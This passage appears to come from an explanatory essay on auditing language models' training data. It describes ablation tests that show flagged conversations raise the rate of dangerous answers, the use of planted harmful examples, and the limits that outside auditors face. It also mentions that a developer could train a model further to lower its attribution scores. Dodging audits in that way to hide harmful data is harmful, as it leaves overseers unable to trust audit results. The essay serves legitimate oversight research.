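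The auditor then trains five small models on all the data, five without the 1,790 flagged conversations, and five without 1,790 others of similar length and topic. On average, the three groups give dangerous answers to 6.0%, 2.0% and 5.8% of the unused questions, respectively. If the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the 3.8-point difference between the two kinds of removal is about twelve standard errors. The flagged conversations as a group therefore raise the rate of dangerous answers, although many may be harmless. She should also check that the models trained without the flagged conversations still answer ordinary health questions well.

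If one contractor supplied a fifth of the data but two thirds of the flagged conversations, an auditor can train the model without that contractor's 20,000 conversations and compare it with a model trained without 20,000 conversations from the other contractors. This test also works for harmful data that nobody would recognise by reading it.

The planted conversations are the weakest part of the audit. Their error rate applies only to similar harmful data. Grant wants stylometrists to validate their methods on cases like the one at hand for the same reason. If removing the flagged conversations worked no better than removing random ones, the flagged conversations could still have contributed to the behaviour, because other data might be enough to produce it. The small models can only suggest what would happen in the company's own model, so the company would still have to retrain and test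 that model.

### What outside auditors cannot do

An outside auditor who can only prompt the finished model can measure the dangerous answers but can't carry out the rest of this audit. She can't calculate gradients or read activations without the model's parameters, and she can't rank or remove documents without the training data. Some laws require public summaries of that data, but the summaries don't list individual documents.

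Saved versions of the model also matter, because auditors can use them to find the stage at which a behaviour appeared. Xiao and Aranguri could compare OLMo before and after preference training only because its developers publish both versions and the data. Auditors also need the details of the training procedure. According to *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), errors arise when the attribution formula assumes a different optimiser, batch composition, data order or learning rate from the real run. Matching the formula to the real optimiser made the estimates significantly more accurate.

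A developer could run the calculations itself and share only the results, but the auditor would then have to trust that it used the right model and data. The developer could also have lowered certain scores by training the model further. As a partial safeguard, the auditor could supply planted examples before a training run without telling the developer which ones are harmful. She could then measure how many of them the developer's method finds without seeing any of the developer's data. Testing a finished model this way would require a new training run.
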